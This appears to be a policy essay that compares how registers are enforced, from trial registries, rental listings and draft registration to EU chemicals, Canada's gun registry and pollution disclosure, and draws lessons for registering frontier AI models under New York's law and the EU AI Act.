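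Registration is free, and an editor can check it by looking up a number and comparing two dates. The weakness of this check is that a researcher needs only one journal to accept the paper. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 without registering them properly in advance. Journals later published 155 of them (88%), typically a year after the submission, and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only about one in six of the published articles disclosed the problem.

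The rule still led researchers to register 146 of these 176 trials, but they did so after enrolling patients, with a median delay of 193 days. Registering that late shows that a trial exists but can't prove that the researchers chose what to measure before seeing any results.

AI developers are more exposed to gatekeepers than researchers are. A researcher needs only one journal to accept a trial, so if each journal independently rejected unregistered trials 70% of the time, only 17% of those trials would be rejected by five journals in a row. A developer needs many customers, and would lose 70% of its sales if the customers behind those sales refused unregistered models. A gatekeeping rule could therefore work fairly well for AI even if many customers still bought unregistered models.

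The journals' experience also shows why a gatekeeper should look at the register itself. *The BMJ* asked authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of the 72 who answered but had not registered in advance, 60 said they had. Entries can also be nearly empty. Zarin and colleagues found that companies left the trial's main outcome blank in 24% of the entries they added in 2005. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. An editor who checks only that a trial has a registration number will accept an entry with no main outcome.

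### Short-term rentals

In 2015, San Francisco began requiring people who rent out their homes for short stays to register, but only about a fifth had done so a year later. The city could see the listings on Airbnb and similar websites but usually not the addresses. In a 2017 legal settlement, Airbnb and its rival HomeAway agreed to remove unregistered listings by January 2018. Japan made platforms do the same in June 2018, as did New York City in September 2023.

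| Place | Listings before | Listings after |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | About 10,000, autumn 2017 | About 5,500, January 2018 |
| Japan (Airbnb) | About 62,000, spring 2018 | About 13,800, June 2018 |
| New York City (Airbnb, stays under 30 days) | About 22,000, August 2023 | Fewer than 5,000, October 2023 |

Some of the apparent rise in compliance in the table may come from owners who gave up their listings instead of registering them. If hosts had registered 2,000 of San Francisco's 10,000 listings before the platforms began to check, and all 5,500 that remained afterward, the compliance rate would have risen from 20% to 100%. But hosts would have registered only 3,500 of the 8,000 unregistered listings, or 44%, and the other 4,500 would have disappeared. Some of those were probably dormant, so the city probably lost fewer than 4,500 real rentals.

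Hosts in New York City mainly responded by giving up short-term listings on the platforms, and most could not have registered if they had wanted to. The city refuses to register anyone who rents out a whole flat for less than 30 days while staying elsewhere, so its scheme is closer to licensing. By late August 2023, hosts had sent in about 3,800 applications and officials had approved about 290. Thousands of listings remained on Airbnb with a new 30-day minimum stay, which put them outside the rule. Some hosts turned to social media or classified advertisements, where no platform checked for a registration number.

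In Japan, much of the fall in listings was temporary. Hosts had registered only about 2,200 homes under the new law when it took effect, but about 17,000 a year later. Airbnb initially kept more listings than that because hotels and inns with other permits could stay. The paperwork was heavy, and many hosts had evidently not finished it when Airbnb began deleting listings. A gatekeeper should start checking only once the register can process applications as fast as they arrive. An AI register like New York's should be able to do this easily, because filings don't need approval.

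A platform's software can compare a registration number with the city's list before taking a booking. New York City charges a few dollars for each check and can fine a platform up to $1,500 for a booking it failed to verify. A platform that earns perhaps $100 from a booking has little reason to skip the check.

A developer that withdraws its model from New York or Europe would be the equivalent of a deleted listing. Every developer still bound by the law might then be registered, while residents kept using the withdrawn model through a foreign website.

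### Driving licences, student aid and the draft

The United States has not drafted anyone since the 1970s, but men aged 18 to 25 must register with the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft. Someone who doesn't register can face up to five years in prison or a $250,000 fine, but according to Sandboxx's *Military draft registration is going down, so Congress wants to take action*, nobody has been prosecuted since 1986. With the chance of punishment that close to zero, Becker's model predicts that almost nobody would register, but 84% of the men required to register had done so in 2023.

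In 46 US states and territories, laws link Selective Service registration to a driving licence or something similar, often by registering a man when he applies. The Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2024) attributes more than 1.17 million registrations, about 62% of all those processed in 2023, to these laws. A clerk or a computer does the checking at almost no extra cost, because the applicant has already given his name, age and address.

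The Massachusetts National Guard's *About Selective Service System* reports that only 8.5% of the state's 18-year-old men had registered in 2023, compared with 90% or more in neighbouring states. The most likely reason is that Massachusetts has a weak or missing link between registration and driving licences, though the National Guard doesn't give a reason. At the end of 2025, Massachusetts had 152,570 registered men aged 18 to 25, while Connecticut, with about half the population, had 196,529.

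Student aid provides a test of what happens when a registration condition is removed. Until recently, men had to register with the Selective Service to get federal student aid. They could do so by ticking a box on the aid form, which historically brought in about 20% of each year's registrations. In 2020, Congress passed a law that ended both the condition and the box. The number of registered men fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 15.2 million in 2023, and the agency attributed most of the decline to this change. By the end of 2025 it was 14.9 million, according to the Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026), and the registration rate had dropped to 78.7%.

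The fall in the registration rate exaggerates the effect of losing the aid form. The rate fell by 5.6 percentage points in three years, but the published figures imply that the number of men who should have registered also rose, from about 18.5 million to 18.9 million. If that number had stayed the same, the rate would have been about 80.5%. Losing a route that had supplied a fifth of registrations therefore lowered the rate by at most about four points by 2025, perhaps because gatekeepers overlap and many men who would once have ticked the box on the aid form now register when they get a licence.

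The agency has also tried persuasion, but that didn't stop the decline. ABC News (2026) reported that the agency mailed 966,665 letters in 2025 to press men to comply, and that much of its budget of about $30 million a year goes to outreach and advertising.

In December 2025 Congress passed a law that moves the duty to register for the draft from individual men to the Selective Service System, as Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026) explains. The agency is to identify and register men from other federal records, starting on 19 December 2026. It sent proposed rules to the White House in March but withdrew them on 23 July, according to Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (2026). Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration, sees the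 withdrawal as a sign of political nervousness. The agency had still published no details on 27 November, according to COMD's campaign leaflet *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), so it may well miss the December start date.

When registration is automatic, the compliance rate is meaningless because people no longer have to register themselves, and coverage depends on the other databases. According to the leaflet, the agency is likely to write to men whose records are incomplete, and one of their options is to ignore the letter. For AI, the closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to designate a model it has not been notified about. But the Commission has nothing like the Social Security files and would have to use public evidence of the kind Epoch AI collects.

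### Chemicals in the European Union

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, works on the principle of "no data, no market". A company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance in a year unless it has registered the substance with the European Chemicals Agency. For substances already in use, the law gave companies up to ten years to prepare a full dossier if they sent in a short, free pre-registration in the second half of 2008.

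Officials had expected about 180,000 pre-registrations, and companies sent about 2.7 million. Many companies had no firm plan to complete a registration and were protecting their right to keep selling. When the last deadline passed in 2018, companies had completed about 88,000 registrations for roughly 21,500 substances, while officials had forecast around 30,000 substances. No register of this kind existed before, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. The shortfall of about 8,500 substances could mean that companies dropped them or cut production below a tonne, that some broke the law, or that the forecast was too high, and as with the rental listings, the count alone isn't enough to tell.

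National inspectors and customs officers enforce the law, but industrial customers do much of the everyday checking. A supplier normally prints the registration number on the safety sheet that accompanies a hazardous substance, and a buyer can look it up on the agency's website in a few minutes. Buyers have their own reason to check, since a factory that depends on an unregistered solvent could suddenly lose its supply. Registration itself can cost a company tens of thousands of euros in fees and far more in laboratory tests.

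Some activity could move abroad. The law mostly exempts substances in finished goods, so a manufacturer can use an unregistered dye in a factory outside the EU and import the dyed cloth. An AI rule could leave the same gap if it covered European companies that use an unregistered model but not those that buy reports, code or designs that a foreign contractor produced with one.

### The proposal for AI models

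*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying this approach to AI. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote it, had also co-written the Carnegie Endowment's earlier call for a national registry. Developers would have to register each frontier model before releasing it, and third parties using such a model would have to check that it was registered. Those that didn't check would face fines, based on turnover for large organisations. Developers would also face fines, but as a secondary measure.

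The government would make checking easy by publishing a searchable list and giving each model a unique number, and developers could show a digital certificate or a logo. The duty on customers could begin 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give people time to learn about it. McKernon and colleagues compare the rule to those that require banks to verify their customers' identities and American pharmacies to confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. They expect it to work best between businesses and see little point in prosecuting ordinary chatbot users.

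The argument for the rule is that it needs few inspectors. A phone maker that risks a fine for building an unregistered model into its phones will demand a guarantee in its contract that the model is registered, and the developer then has to register to keep the sale.

No government appears to have adopted the proposal. Neither New York's law nor Article 52 of the EU's AI Act puts a duty on developers' customers, and the registration clause of the FRONTIER Act doesn't seem to either. The AI Act does contain a narrower rule of this kind, which predates the proposal. Public authorities may not use a "high-risk" AI system, such as certain software for deciding who gets welfare benefits, if they find that its provider has not registered it in an EU database. That rule covers particular applications, not the large models they are built on.

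Customers may not know which models should be on the list. Under the proposal, they need not verify a model that falls below the threshold, so a missing entry could mean that the developer broke the law or that the law didn't apply. A hospital choosing a chatbot can't calculate its training compute. To be safe, it might refuse every model without a registration number, which would hurt small developers whose models are exempt. Letting exempt developers file a one-page declaration and appear on a second list could avoid this.

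Cost is another problem. If 100,000 businesses each spent an hour a year on the check, at $50 an hour, they would spend $5 million a year to make sure that perhaps ten developers had filed. An official could write to all ten for far less. Gatekeeping makes sense for AI only if a few large gatekeepers do most of the checking, or if the customers are already checking something else.

### Who could check a registration number

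Government purchasing is the easiest place to start. American federal agencies already require contractors to register in a central database before they can win most contracts, and adding a line about AI registration would cost almost nothing. A developer that sells mainly to the public might earn only 2% of its revenue from government, but in the example above that is about twice the share needed to make registering worthwhile.

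Large companies could make registration a condition of doing business without a new law. Commercial contracts commonly include a promise to comply with the law, and a developer that operates in New York without a current filing would probably be breaking that promise. Lawyers for a bank or an insurer can confirm the filing in a minute on the state's public list. They can't check compliance with Article 52 this way unless the Commission publishes its list.

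App stores are few and powerful, and they have already enforced a permit requirement in China. Shortly before the country's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits. Many of those apps were unofficial front ends for OpenAI's models. But app stores can't always tell which model an app uses, and users can reach most chatbots through a web browser.

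Insurers could refuse to sell or renew a policy for a developer without a registration number. But they look closely at a customer only about once a year, and the richest developers could manage without insurance. Cloud providers could apply a stronger check, since they can refuse the computing power that a developer needs for training.

Most of these gatekeepers can influence a developer only if it has something to sell, so they can't influence one that uses its model only for its own research. The exceptions are the cloud providers and, to some extent, the insurers.

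### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken the check because nobody has to buy them. Once a developer has published the parameters, a user can copy them to a private machine and run them without an account, an app or a contract. The developer may also have little to lose. If it gives the model away to win attention or hurt a competitor, it loses no sale when a customer refuses the model.

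Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, could ask for a registration number before accepting an upload. They can see how many parameters a model has, so they could exempt small models automatically without examining every file. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters would have to train on about 2,400 trillion tokens to reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations, far more than in any known training run. A model with 400 billion parameters would need only about 42 trillion tokens, so the host would have to ask its developer how many it used.

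A host can refuse a model's original upload more easily than it can refuse copies of it. Users rename models, compress them and train them further, and changing even one parameter changes a file's digital fingerprint. A developer's signature can prove that a file is the registered version, but an unsigned file might be a modified copy of a registered model, an exempt model or an unregistered one. People can also share files directly or through a foreign site. In September 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models withheld permission from individuals and companies based in the EU, but the licence could not stop copies from circulating there.

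This damages the register less than it seems to. Developers usually announce an open-weight model to attract users, so the authority will know about it and can write to the developer without a gatekeeper's help. The check matters more for businesses that use the model. A bank running a downloaded model on its own computers could still be required to look up the original developer, and its auditors could ask whether it had. That requirement would not reach a private user with a few powerful machines, and the bank could not look up a developer that published its model anonymously.

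## What enforcement costs

Gatekeepers do some of the enforcement, but an authority still has to process filings, check them and pursue those who don't file. Canada's firearms programme cost more than a billion dollars, and Parliament then abolished the part of the register that covered most of the country's guns.

### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada had required owners to register handguns since 1934. The Firearms Act of 1995 extended this requirement to rifles and shotguns (long guns) and made every gun owner hold a licence. Owners had until 1 January 2001 to get the licence and until 1 January 2003 to register their guns.

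Canada's Department of Justice told Parliament in 1995 that the Canadian Firearms Program would cost C$119 million and bring in C$117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers about C$2 million to pay. By March 2002 the department had spent about C$688 million and collected C$59 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The auditors gave up trying to verify these figures because the department's financial information was so poor. Their follow-up, *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006), gave a net cost of C$946 million by March 2005.

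The RCMP's *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010), by the federal police force that later ran the programme, concluded that the programme had cost taxpayers more than 500 times the original estimate of C$2 million. That comparison is a little unfair, because the estimate was the small difference between two large forecasts. The programme's direct spending to March 2005 was C$961 million, about eight times the forecast spending.

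Part of the overrun came from bad assumptions about paperwork. The department had expected errors or omissions in 20% of licence applications and 40% of registrations, but found them in about 90%, so staff had to contact far more owners than planned. It had budgeted C$4.60 to process a registration and soon raised this to C$16.28 for an owner's first gun. The form had fields for details that might help criminal investigators but were unnecessary for classifying most guns. The department eventually concluded that the form itself discouraged people from complying.

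The computer system was another expensive mistake. Contractors built it while the forms, rules and legislation were still changing, and by 1999 the department had ordered more than 1,000 changes. A small change to a form could take three to six months and cost millions of dollars. After three years the department decided to replace the system, and by 2006 the expected cost of the replacement had reached at least C$90 million.

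Political resistance raised the cost. Five provinces declined to administer the programme, so the federal government had to set up its own offices there. It also reduced, waived and refunded fees, partly to encourage owners to file, giving up money meant to pay for the register. Parliament had little warning, because the department obtained 70% of its funding for the programme through supplementary requests. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-Fourth Report* says such requests attract little interest outside Parliament and the civil service.

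### The cost per gun

The RCMP's yearly figures add up to a net cost of C$1,228 million from 1995 to March 2009. Owners had registered about 7 million guns, so the net cost was about C$175 per gun.

| What is counted | Amount | Per gun |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, net, 1995 to March 2009 | C$1,228 million | C$175 |
| Registration only, planned for 2008–09 | C$22.3 million | C$3.20 a year |
| Estimated saving from no longer registering long guns | C$1.2–4.0 million a year | C$0.18–0.62 a year |

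Besides the register, the C$175 covers licensing and screening nearly 2 million owners, payments to provinces, and the cost of imprisoning people under the longer sentences that came with the law. It leaves out what provinces spent on enforcement and what owners and dealers spent on complying. Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada cited two parliamentary studies that put these costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

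The last row, which uses only the 6.5 million long guns, shows a small saving because the government would still have needed most of the staff and computers for handguns and licences. By 2009 the government had already paid for the expensive part of the register, and keeping long guns on it cost little.

### Compliance, amnesties and abolition

About 1.6 million long guns, or one in five, were still unregistered when the first grace period ended on 30 June 2003, according to NRA-ILA's *1.6 Million Shun Gun Registry* (2003), the American gun lobby's summary of a newspaper report. That implies about 80% compliance, but the government was unsure how many guns there were. Its estimates of the total, including handguns, went from 7 million to 5.9 million and then to 7.9 million. If owners had registered 6.3 million guns and the true total was 9 million, compliance was 70%.

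Either rate is far higher than those in New York or Connecticut, even though several provinces refused to prosecute. Nova Scotia's justice minister left such cases to federal prosecutors, arguing that it made "no sense to clog up the courts" with them (Government of Nova Scotia, *N.S. Transfers Firearms Registration Prosecutions*, 2003). The Ontario Federation of Anglers and Hunters counted five such provinces, including Ontario, the largest, in *O.F.A.H. applauds decision by provinces on firearms registry* (2003). But Canadians needed a licence to buy ammunition, which gave anyone who wanted to keep shooting a reason to stay in the system. The government also already had the names of most owners when it asked them to register their guns.

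Canada's Conservative government, which took office in 2006 and wanted to end long-gun registration, began an amnesty that May for owners of unregistered long guns who were taking steps to comply. It extended the amnesty repeatedly, eventually to May 2013. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2006)* (2011) states that the government preferred incentives to "forced compliance through enforcement measures". The order also reports that the share of owners with a valid licence fell from 82% to 76% while the incentives were in place. The government suggested that the fall might have been worse without them, which is possible. But the extensions rewarded waiting, as repeated tax amnesties do, and all 15 comments in a 2010 consultation opposed another extension.

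The register also had many errors. To encourage filing and reduce its workload, the firearms centre had accepted incomplete applications before the 2003 deadline. When almost 142,000 guns later changed hands and were first checked, the make had to be corrected for 12% of them and the serial number for 3%. The centre also had trouble following up. When it cancelled registrations because the owners' licences had expired, 23% of its notices were undeliverable. It didn't know what had happened to 62% of the guns whose registrations it cancelled between July and October 2005, because only the police could seize them and the police didn't have to report back.

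Canada's Parliament ended long-gun registration in April 2012 and ordered the records destroyed (*An Act to amend the Criminal Code and the Firearms Act*, 2012). Cost was one of the main arguments for abolition. In *Savings would fall between $1.6 million and $4-million*, Maclean's reported that the public safety minister's spokesman had put the registry's cost at C$2 billion, while a study for the RCMP found that abolition would save a few million dollars a year and at most 63 jobs. The registry had gone over budget, but abolishing it couldn't recover the money. Quebec sued to keep its share of the records, lost in 2015, and opened its own register in 2018.

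### Clinical trial results

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public website, usually within a year of finishing the main data collection. This duty is separate from registering the trial at the start. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for failing to post results.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and 64% by the time of the study, and the FDA had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities.

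The late trials were easy to find, so difficulty of detection doesn't excuse the FDA. DeVito and colleagues identified them by downloading the government's public data, and their university group kept updating the list automatically. About 1,500 trials still had no results. If an official had spent a full working day on each, writing to the sponsor and reading the reply, the backlog would have taken about seven person-years.

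The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, more than 13 years after Congress created the penalty. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful of these notices and, as far as is publicly known, had collected no fines. It usually sends a preliminary letter first, and most sponsors that receive one then post their results. These letters seem to work, as they did for chemical sites, but the FDA has sent them for only a small fraction of the late trials. Universities and hospitals run many of these trials, and the FDA may be reluctant to punish them for late paperwork because it depends on their cooperation.

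### The American register of company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, so that criminals couldn't hide behind anonymous firms. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) opened the register on 1 January 2024 and gave existing companies a year to file. It expected filings from about 32.6 million of them. A company that deliberately failed to file risked a fine of about $600 a day, and the people responsible risked up to two years in prison.

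By early December 2024, a month before the deadline, FinCEN had received about 10 million reports, roughly 30% of the expected total. On 3 December a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide. An appeals court restored it on 23 December, but another panel of the same court blocked it again three days later. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025, but a second Texas order suspended the reporting requirement until February, when FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March.

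That deadline never took effect for most companies. On 2 March the Treasury, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies or citizens. On 21 March FinCEN issued a rule exempting every company formed in the United States, which removed more than 99% of those the law had covered. The exemption was still in place when a federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2025.

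We can't tell what the compliance rate would have been without the court orders, because many owners had presumably planned to file in the last month and the orders gave them a good reason to wait. Owners who filed early had paid for nothing. FinCEN put the cost of filing at about $85 for the simplest companies, so 10 million reports cost their owners at least $850 million. The next time Congress creates a register, some of these owners will probably wait to see whether it lasts.

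### Running costs and political costs

FinCEN estimated that its computer system would cost about $72 million to build, or a little over $2 for each company it expected to register. That was far less per company than Canada's registry cost, but FinCEN's registry lost nearly all its registrants within 15 months of opening.

A register's budget covers staff, computers and postage. Officials and politicians who punish people for not complying can also lose votes, donations or the cooperation of other governments. More money would have helped Canada correct its records, but it would not have persuaded Nova Scotia to prosecute hunters. With a few extra staff, the FDA could have written to every late sponsor.

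A register's expense and the political opposition to it affect each other. The cost overrun on Canada's gun registry gave opponents their best argument, and the government's concessions to gun owners reduced the fees that were meant to pay for the registry. A cheap register is therefore somewhat easier to defend, though the ownership register shows that a low cost may not be enough.

The number of people bound by a law also matters. Two million gun owners, or the owners of 32 million companies, include many voters, most of whom have done nothing wrong and experience the law only as paperwork. Ten AI developers have few votes, but each can pay for lobbyists and a long lawsuit. A government can also negotiate with them more easily, and a concession to one attracts less attention than a national amnesty.

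### What an AI register would cost

An AI register avoids most of the running costs of Canada's register because it has so few registrants. New York's office would need little more than a web form and a secure place to store the answers. Checking the answers takes much longer than collecting them, particularly if the register covers models as well as companies.

The table gives a rough yearly budget for a register of ten developers that together train 20 models above the threshold each year. All the inputs are guesses. A technical specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, and needs six months to check one model's training compute against computing records.

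| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Receiving filings and maintaining the portal | $0.2 million |
| Looking for missing developers and writing to them | $0.2 million |
| Checking the facts about 20 models | $3.0 million |
| One contested case, with lawyers and expert witnesses | $1.5 million |
| Total | $4.9 million |

Checking makes up about 60% of the total. If the authority checked a random quarter of the models instead, checking would cost $0.75 million and the total would fall to $2.65 million. The contested case would then be the largest expense. It would cost about four times what New York could collect in daily fines over a year, so the office would bring such a case to set an example or obtain a court order, not to raise money.

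New York's disclosure statement contains no facts about models, so the office has little to check from registration alone. But it must also handle incident reports and quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, and that work requires technical staff. The New York State Senate's text of the law lets the state charge large developers for "all direct and indirect costs" of administering these duties. If ten developers split $4.9 million equally, each would pay $490,000, just under 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

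This arrangement protects the office from the state's budget problems, but the state presumably has to advance the money for staff in the first year, because the office can't identify the developers that will pay until it has staff. A developer that disputes its share could also delay payment.

Hiring has only recently begun. Spangler reports that the office's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at an AI security company. His appointment was announced on 21 September 2026, and the registration portal opened seven weeks later. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. According to EconoTimes, the unit had an incoming leader, Cristy Phillips, and was still hiring. Neither body appears to have published a budget or staffing plan, and the law doesn't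 make clear whether developers' payments can fund the attorney general's unit.

A handful of people can run New York's register and write to anyone missing from it, but they are probably too few to check technical claims or fight a well-funded developer in court while also reading incident reports. Specialists who can audit a training run can earn several times a civil servant's salary at the companies they would be auditing, so the office may struggle to hire them even if developers fund it.

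The EU's AI Office is much larger. The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it created the office in 2024 and reported more than 125 in 2025, with initial funding of €46.5 million. But many of the staff work on research, innovation and other policy, and only some supervise general-purpose models. If providers notified 100 models and each took one person six months to check, the work would occupy 50 people for a year, or 40% of a staff of 125, so the office will have to choose which notifications to examine closely. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no equivalent of New York's charge on developers, so supervision of these models has to compete for money with the Commission's other spending.

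The political consequences of enforcement are harder to forecast. In Canada, provinces refused to enforce a national law, while New York has passed a state law that the national government opposes. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy". Fining a famous company over a missing form could start a constitutional fight that puts the whole RAISE Act at risk, so the state may prefer to settle quietly with anyone who files late. That would be sensible for an honest mistake, but settling with a developer that openly refused to file would show others that they could refuse too.

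## How registration changes behaviour

Registration can be expensive and politically divisive, so it would be easier to justify if it made people behave more safely as well as informing the state. It might do so in three ways. Owners may take more care with something the police can trace to them. A company may change its practices because the public can see its record. Someone who has to state a plan in advance will find it harder to pretend later that the plan was different. All three would change what people do, whereas the Colombians who kept declaring their wealth after a tax amnesty mainly changed what they reported.

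### Tracing guns to their owners

When American police recover a gun at a crime scene, the federal government can usually trace it through the manufacturer and dealer to the first buyer. In most states the trace stops there, because private resales leave no official record. A register lets police trace the gun to its latest registered owner. Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control, argues that this deters "straw purchases", in which someone buys a gun for a person who can't legally own one or doesn't want the police to trace it to them.

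Some support for this argument comes from crime guns recovered in 25 American cities. Webster, Vernick and Hepburn reported in 2001 that in cities whose states had both registration and licensing, dealers in the same state had originally sold about 34% of these guns. The figure was 73% where the state had only one of the two systems and 84% where it had neither. The combination probably made it harder for criminals to get guns from legal buyers nearby. But criminals in the states with both systems still had guns, mostly from elsewhere, and the study did not measure whether they committed fewer crimes. The study also grouped states that only registered guns with states that only licensed buyers, so it can't show the effect of registration alone.

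Reviews of the effect on violence have the same difficulty. The Community Guide's *Violence*, by an American public health task force, considered registration and licensing together and found too little evidence to judge them. Eight estimates showed more violence under such laws and eight showed less. Most of the data came from 1981 or earlier. The task force has no plans to update the review.

RAND, a research organisation, spent a decade reviewing American gun laws. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) called the evidence on registration and sales records inconclusive and found limited evidence that licensing reduces suicides. Announcing the final edition of its review, which covers 207 studies, RAND (2026) expressed more confidence that permit-to-purchase laws, a form of licensing, may reduce homicides, but it announced no similar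 progress on registration. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that even the evidence on permits is graded only "limited", two steps below the top grade.

One of the more favourable results for permits comes from *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, which associated permit laws covering all guns with an 18% lower rate of gun homicide (plausible range 2% to 32%). Background checks without a permit system made no clear difference. If a state that issues permits also records who owns which gun, the 18% includes any effect of those records. A study this imprecise would also probably miss the effect of a register that prevented one gun homicide in thirty, even though that would save many lives.

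Canada's gun laws also combined several measures. Langmann (2020), in *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada*, found no overall reduction in male suicide from the laws of 1991, 1994 and 2001, which included screening, training and licensing. Some middle-aged men appeared to switch from guns to hanging. The abolition of long-gun registration in 2012 comes closer to testing registration alone, because owners still needed a licence afterwards. But handguns, which account for more than half of Canada's gun homicides, stayed on the register, so researchers would be looking for a change in a fairly small number of deaths.

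Records can help investigators without deterring anyone. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* used the state's records of handgun sales to show that between 2010 and 2021 police recovered more and more crime guns soon after a legal purchase. Traceability evidently did not stop those guns from reaching criminals, although legal sales were also rising and the problem might have been worse without the records. The study also found a rise in privately made guns, which often have no serial number to trace.

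### Publishing toxic releases

The evidence for public exposure is better, and most of it comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, the American pollution register described earlier. The EPA first published its figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. He also looked at share prices, using a method that compares each share's return with what it would normally have earned given the market's movement that day:

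abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Hamilton found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns when the data came out, meaning that their shares performed worse than expected given the market's movement. The average loss was about $4.1 million in market value on the first day. Investors had apparently learned something new, perhaps that a company faced larger clean-up costs or stricter regulation than they had assumed.

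In 1997, Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in the same industry. Shareholder pressure on managers is the most obvious explanation, but there are others. A company with unusually high emissions in the first year might have emitted less later anyway, and a company that was already planning to modernise an old plant would also have reported a large reduction.

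Some companies may have moved their waste rather than reduced it. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) studied chemical companies over several years in which waste figures were published. Companies with larger stock market losses later released less on site but sent more waste elsewhere, with a negligible effect on the total. If that waste went to a well-run treatment plant, the public still benefited, but anyone who saw only the on-site figures would have overestimated the improvement.

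Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA has attributed much of the decline to publication. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, tested this on oil refineries using differences in regulation between states. Her results suggest that ordinary pollution rules contributed to some of the decline. A refinery that installs equipment to meet a limit on one pollutant may also release less of another, whether or not anyone publishes the figures.

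Campa (2012) tests the effect of publicity more directly in *Press and Leaks*, because every plant in her data had to report while the likelihood of press attention varied. She followed 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage and reported lower emissions. Places with many newspapers may also have more active residents or stricter local officials, so the finding isn't conclusive, but it is hard to explain if publicity has no effect.

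All of these studies rely on what companies said they released. Plants usually estimate their releases instead of measuring them. If a plant reports 100 tonnes one year and then adopts a formula that gives 60, its reported releases fall even if its actual releases do not. A plant can also stop reporting by staying just below a threshold. In 2006 de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match a fall in the measured concentrations. The figures for lead and nitric acid also had unnatural-looking digit patterns. So publication probably reduced some pollution, but by less than the reported 40% fall suggests.

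### Declaring a trial's purpose in advance

A clinical trial can measure dozens of things, including deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on each of 20 independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of appearing beneficial on at least one. A researcher who chooses the main outcome after seeing the data can therefore often report a success. Registering the main outcome in advance removes that choice, or at least lets readers notice if the outcome was changed.

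Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government agency, funded them all. Nearly all the institute's large trials are published, so unpublished failures can't explain much of the result.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
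|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| Paper named a main outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Compared treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

The share of trials reporting a success fell from 57% to 8%. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main one. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, between 12 and 14 of the 25 could have reported a success, depending on whether the twelve include the two that actually did. That range is 48% to 56%, close to the earlier rate.

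But every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin considered these explanations and said that their design doesn't allow a causal conclusion.

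ClinicalTrials.gov, the register they used, opened to the public in 2000, but their own tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. The Women's Health Study of aspirin and vitamin E, for example, dates from 1991. Researchers could still have registered the later trials before analysing the results, but in most cases they can't have entered a main outcome there before the work began. Some of the change may therefore reflect stricter habits among researchers that developed alongside the register.

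Low success rates are also common in other very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them, and 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. That rate is well below the heart trials' 57% in the earlier period and well above their 8% in the later one, so the heart trials may have been unusual in both periods. Registration probably reduced selective reporting, but the drop of 49 percentage points is too large to attribute entirely to it.

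### What New York's register could change

If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, investigators have to find out which account ran the agent, which model it used and who developed the model to reach the people responsible. New York's register helps only with the last step, by giving the state a contact person and a list of owners. The disclosure statement contains nothing like a gun's serial number, which can lead the police to an entry in a register, so it would not let investigators connect an attack with a developer.

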